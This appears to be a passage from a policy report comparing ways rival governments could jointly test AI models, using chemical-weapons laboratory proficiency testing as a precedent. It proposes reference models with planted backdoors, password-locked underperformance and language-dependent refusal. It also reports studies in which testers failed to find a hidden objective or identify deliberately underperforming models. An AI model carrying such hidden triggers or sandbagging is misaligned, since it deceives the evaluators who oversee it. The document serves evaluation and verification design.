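UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes the third and largest exercise, in 2025, in which the members tested models working as agents, with about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 tools in nine languages. One half of the exercise, led by Singapore, looked at fraud and leaks of sensitive information. In its best language, one model had a pass rate of about 57% and the other about 35%, compared with about 99% in some earlier conversation tests. The models and tasks were different, so the drop is only a rough sign that agents are harder to make safe. Two AI judges disagreed with human markers about 23% and 28% of the time, and were too lenient in most languages.

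Britain led the other half, on cybersecurity. Testers from Britain, Australia and the EU first ran two open models with the same settings, then changed one setting at a time. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's answers more random, lowered one model's accuracy but hardly affected the other's. Doubling the amount of text the agents could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, barely increased their successes. The agents also ran into faults in the test computers on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. A low score can therefore partly reflect faults in the test, and a rival might not believe the faults were accidental.

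The United States helped lead the first exercise and contributed analysis to the cyber tests in the second, but it isn't listed as a participant in the third. It did attend the Network's 2025 meeting in Vancouver, according to the Australian Department of Industry. The other members went ahead without American testers, which is an advantage of a network. But the arrangement also allowed the country with the strongest models to skip the Network's biggest exercise and remain a member.

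None of these exercises involved an unreleased model. The American and British institutes tested one as a pair. US AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes their work on that model before its release in October 2024. Anthropic gave both institutes early access, which it would probably not have offered to a laboratory in Beijing.

### What the members agree on

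By early 2026 the members had agreed on some basic principles. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, read transcripts to catch errors and report how uncertain the results are. They should also consider other languages and cultures. The members hadn't settled how much to publish, how to test a whole product instead of just the model inside it, or whether every test needs a theory of how the ability it measures could cause harm.

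They turned the points they agreed on into their first guidance document, completed around the time of a meeting in Seoul. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the guidance is meant for outside evaluators. It covers choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, getting a model's best performance and keeping useful logs.

Three members also published papers on the open questions. Canada's institute favours as much openness as possible, but would withhold dangerous test questions and jailbreaks. Singapore's institute recommends testing systems in realistic environments and measuring how they reach a result as well as the result itself. France's institute advises evaluators who are short of time or money to work out first which decision a test could change.

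A Chinese laboratory could follow all of this advice without joining anything. Common methods would make its results easier to compare with American ones, which the pilot showed is very useful. But guidance can't show that a laboratory followed it honestly.

### China's side

CnAISDA, which looks like a natural Chinese partner for the Network, is mainly a diplomatic body. It launched in February 2025 on the sidelines of an AI summit in Paris (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*). It brings existing organisations together to represent China abroad and advise the government, so Beijing didn't have to choose one of them. Its address and phone number are at Tsinghua University. Its leaders say the government supports it, which Singer and colleagues find credible, but the exact relationship is unclear.

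The CnAISDA members that test models include the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Some of their tests check for answers that Beijing considers harmful to China's image, while others check whether a model could help someone make dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues warn that the quality of this work is sometimes hard to judge. A network that admits laboratories would suit China better than one that admits a single national institute, because Beijing could send CnAISDA to the meetings and let one or two of its members do the testing.

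WAICO is further from being a testing body. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) records that representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on July 16. The next day, at the opening of a conference, Xi called it a response to the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

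SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists WAICO's three priorities, which are to help developing countries build AI skills, match countries that need AI with suppliers, and support the United Nations. Testing models is not among them, but the agreement lets WAICO's Council create subsidiary bodies and working groups, so the members could add testing later without founding another organisation.

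WAICO's growth is the clearest change since July. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on July 31, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), and SESEC counts 37 members. They include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, but no member of the G7 group of rich democracies. SESEC notes that WAICO was still settling its leadership. Most members have limited AI capabilities of their own, according to SESEC, so few could check an American or Chinese result.

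Kenya is the only country in both WAICO and the International Network. It contributed tasks and Swahili translations to the Network's agent exercise. It could therefore carry test methods between the two groups, but it couldn't bring the United States and China together on its own.

### How chemical laboratories check one another

The best precedent for a network that includes rivals comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out inspections under the convention. When its inspectors send samples off-site, at least two designated laboratories must analyse them.

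Member states run these laboratories, many through their armed forces. The United States, Russia, China, India and Britain have all had at least one. The American ones have included Lawrence Livermore, which also designs nuclear weapons, and the Chinese ones a military institute for chemical defence.

A laboratory earns its designation through proficiency tests. One laboratory prepares samples, for example by adding traces of a nerve agent's breakdown products to soil or water, and another marks the results. The laboratories taking the test don't know what is in the samples and have 15 days to identify the relevant chemicals, supporting each answer with at least two analytical techniques. A laboratory gets a lower grade if it misses a chemical and fails if it reports one that isn't there. To qualify, it needs at least two As and a B in three consecutive tests. It has to keep taking the tests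 to stay on the list, and even well-known laboratories sometimes lose their status.

The OPCW takes further precautions with real samples. The inspected country may keep a portion of each one to check the results later. The OPCW divides the rest among the chosen laboratories. It also sends them blanks, which contain nothing of interest, and controls, which contain a chemical it has added. The containers are coded, so a laboratory that tried to lie about the real sample would risk giving a wrong answer about a control.

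In March 2018 somebody poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter with a nerve agent in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russia. OPCW inspectors collected their own samples, and four designated laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical. Sergei Lavrov, Russia's foreign minister, then said that a Swiss laboratory in Spiez had also found traces of BZ, a different chemical weapon. The OPCW explained that its staff had put a BZ ingredient in a control sample to check the laboratory's work.

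Four laboratories had agreed on what the poison was, so the argument was now about who had used it. The analysis couldn't show that, and Russia still denied responsibility. In November 2019 Russia and the Western countries agreed to add this family of nerve agents to the convention's list of controlled chemicals.

The network wasn't safe from its own members, either. In April 2018 Dutch intelligence caught four Russian military intelligence officers trying to break into the OPCW's Wi-Fi from a car park next door. The Dutch government said they had planned to travel on to the OPCW-designated laboratory in Spiez, Switzerland.

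The OPCW's laboratory network relies on a central institution, so it does not prove that a network can replace one. The OPCW has about 500 staff, who collect the samples, divide them, choose the laboratories and guard the records. The laboratories are trusted partly because rivals share a central body that none of them controls.

### A reference model with planted behaviours

An AI network could copy the proficiency test fairly closely. The organisers would take a model that anyone can download, make several copies, and train a known hidden behaviour into some of them. One copy might insert a harmless but recognisable mistake into code whenever the prompt mentioned a certain city. Another might fail the planted-flaw test unless the prompt contained a password. A third might refuse a request in English but answer it in Swahili. The remaining copies would have nothing planted, like the chemists'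 blanks.

Every laboratory would receive the same files and could confirm this with a hash. The AI test would be better controlled than a soil test, because two portions of soil are never quite identical. The laboratories would have 15 days to report their findings and supply prompts that reproduced them.

A laboratory would be unlikely to pass by guessing. If each of six copies had an even chance of containing a planted behaviour, a laboratory that guessed would get all six right once in 64 tests. It would pass three tests in a row about once in 262,000 tries, even if it didn't have to describe the behaviours.

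Two experiments in 2025 tested whether evaluators could detect problems deliberately trained into a model. In the first, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, but the fourth, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, failed. Later that year, AISI ran a game in which its testers couldn't reliably identify models trained to underperform on purpose.

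Many laboratories might therefore fail a difficult proficiency test today, but the organisers should still run it. If a laboratory can't find a planted hidden ability, its report that a commercial model has none is weak evidence. Two governments would also learn more from seeing their laboratories fail the same test than from assuring each other that their experts are excellent.

Marking would be harder than in chemistry. A chemist can add a measured amount of a substance to water, but a model trained to show a behaviour may show it only 93% of the time, or may develop other unintended behaviours during training. The organisers would have to measure each copy thoroughly before sending it out. Even the blanks would have faults that nobody planted, as every model does. If a laboratory reported one of these, the markers should run the laboratory's prompts on the original model. If the original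 showed the same fault, the laboratory shouldn't lose marks for reporting it.

A proficiency test also measures only competence, so a good laboratory could pass every test and then lie about its own country's model. Coded containers make such lies risky for chemists by hiding which sample is which, but a tester can often recognise a famous model from its style or by asking the model who made it. The organisers could restore some of this blinding by offering a disputed model and two slightly altered copies through identical connections. The laboratories would know whose model it was but not which version was the real one.

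### How many laboratories should agree?

Suppose each laboratory detects a real problem 80% of the time and reports a false one 5% of the time, and their errors are independent. Requiring two laboratories to agree on a finding lowers the false alarm rate to 0.25%, but it also lowers the detection rate to 64%. If one laboratory were American and the other Chinese, either government could also block a finding by having its laboratory report nothing.

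A better design adds a laboratory from a third country and requires any two of the three to agree. This design would catch about 90% of real problems, with a false alarm rate of about 0.7%, and neither rival could block a finding alone. These figures assume that the laboratories' errors are independent. They wouldn't be if all three laboratories used the same software and guidance, so at least one should use its own tools.

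The proficiency tests would need few staff. If ten laboratories each provided five people for 15 working days, twice a year, the tests would take 1,500 person-days a year, or about the work of seven full-time employees. They would also need a small office to organise them. Singapore is a good candidate to host it because it has led multilingual tests for the International Network. Laboratories from different blocs could take turns preparing the models and marking the answers.

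A network would still have trouble testing closed models. The OPCW can send small liquid samples to several countries, but no American developer will send its weights to Beijing, Moscow and Singapore. Testers would have to visit the developer, which raises the same staffing and access problems that an institute would have. As a partial solution, a joint team could run the test at the developer's site, and laboratories from both sides could mark the same transcripts there. This would let them check the marking, but not whether the team had asked the right questions.

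### Testing each other without an institution

Rivals could also test each other's models directly. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models, with some external safeguards relaxed, and both published their findings that August.

The companies were frank enough for the results to be useful. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes. The comparison wasn't entirely fair, since each company knew its own models better and had designed its tests around them.

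The exercise also survived a commercial dispute. Shortly before the results came out, Anthropic accused OpenAI staff of breaking its terms of service and cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude, but said it would keep access open for safety tests.

In 2026 the two companies tried to agree on a more formal version. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* first reported the talks in September. Wallstreetcn's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary, gives the main terms of the draft. Under a legally binding agreement, each company would have had access through a programming interface to the other's commercial models, but not its unreleased ones, and would have promised not to keep the other's data.

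Ehsan (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the talks reached the contract stage before the companies dropped the deal for unknown reasons. Ehsan, who writes for an investment site, suggests two obstacles. A tester could train a cheaper copy of the other company's model on its answers, a practice called distillation. A written warning from a rival would also be damaging evidence in court if the developer released the model anyway and it hurt someone. Elon Musk, who has proposed a similar exchange, said that "the liability in that case would be enormous".

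These are plausible guesses, and developers would face the liability problem at a joint institute too. Ehsan argues that a rule covering every developer would help, because no company would then be at a disadvantage for agreeing to be tested. Each government would have to make the rule for its own companies, since neither could impose it on the other's.

The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies want to launch their own standards body by early 2027, without government oversight. That body could make American tests more consistent, but Beijing has no reason to trust a group of American developers.

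Testing between governments is still one-sided, since CAISI evaluates Chinese models without offering anything in return. A proper exchange would give a Chinese laboratory similar access to an American model, and the paired experiment proposed earlier would do this on a small scale. OpenAI and Anthropic couldn't sign a contract for an exchange covering products they already sell, even though they had done one informally the year before. The governments therefore have a reason to start with a single test of older models rather than a standing agreement.

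### Comparing the three

| | Joint institute | Network of designated laboratories | Reciprocal tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Years to set up, then fairly quick | Perhaps a year to the first proficiency test; slower when several laboratories must report | Months, if both sides agree |
| Cost | About $50 million a year in the earlier example | Mostly existing staff, plus a small office | Lowest |
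| Secrecy | Can test closed models, but gathers many secrets in one place | Good for models anyone can download; poor for closed ones | Owner keeps the weights, but the rival learns how the model fails |
| Credibility in a dispute | Highest, if both sides witness the test | High if rival laboratories agree; low if they split along national lines | Low, because both testers are interested parties |
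| Survival of a crisis | Needs deposits, substitutes and a patient host | Laboratories keep working at home, though joint tests may stop | Ends easily and restarts easily |

Reciprocal tests make the most sense now, while the two governments have little more than a dialogue. As in the Joint Verification Experiment, each side can see quickly whether the other keeps its word. But if Chinese testers called an American model dangerous and the Americans disagreed, no third party could judge who was right.

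A network deals with that by bringing in other laboratories. It works especially well for models that anyone can download, because every laboratory can test an identical copy without the developer having to grant access. A network can also carry on when a member is absent. The United States can skip an exercise, as it apparently did in 2025, without causing job losses or a budget shortfall. IIASA also survived its American crisis, but only after a rescue by private donors and some lobbying in Moscow.

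The institute is worth its much greater cost only if the governments regularly need trusted results about closed models. A limit on unreleased models would create that need. Laboratories in several countries can't all hold such a model safely, and in a reciprocal test, each government has to rely on its rival's testers. A single joint team would expose the model to fewer people and produce one set of logs for both governments to check.

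### How one could lead to another

Two governments could make reciprocal tests useful for a later network by recording them in a common format and keeping the tested models. If their scores differed, they could ask Singapore's institute, or another one acceptable to both, to repeat the test, and this third laboratory would begin the network. If the two governments refused to let anyone else see the logs, the exchange would probably remain a diplomatic gesture.

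The first proficiency test should be open to any competent laboratory, whatever group its country belongs to. The Shanghai AI Laboratory could then take part without China joining the International Network, and CAISI without the United States recognising WAICO. The organisers should publish which laboratories passed, even though governments might not like it, because a list of every laboratory that took part wouldn't help anyone choose testers for a real dispute.

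A network would need to become more like an institute once it had to collect evidence itself. The staff who prepared reference models could start witnessing tests at developers' sites, then guard the logs and the commitments to model weights. The governments should add these jobs one at a time, as specific agreements require them. If they never agree on limits, the small office would be enough.

A joint institute should also be able to fall back to a network. If it lost a member, the laboratories that supplied its testers could keep taking the proficiency tests at home, using models that anyone can download. This would keep their skills current and their methods comparable until the governments were ready to work together again.
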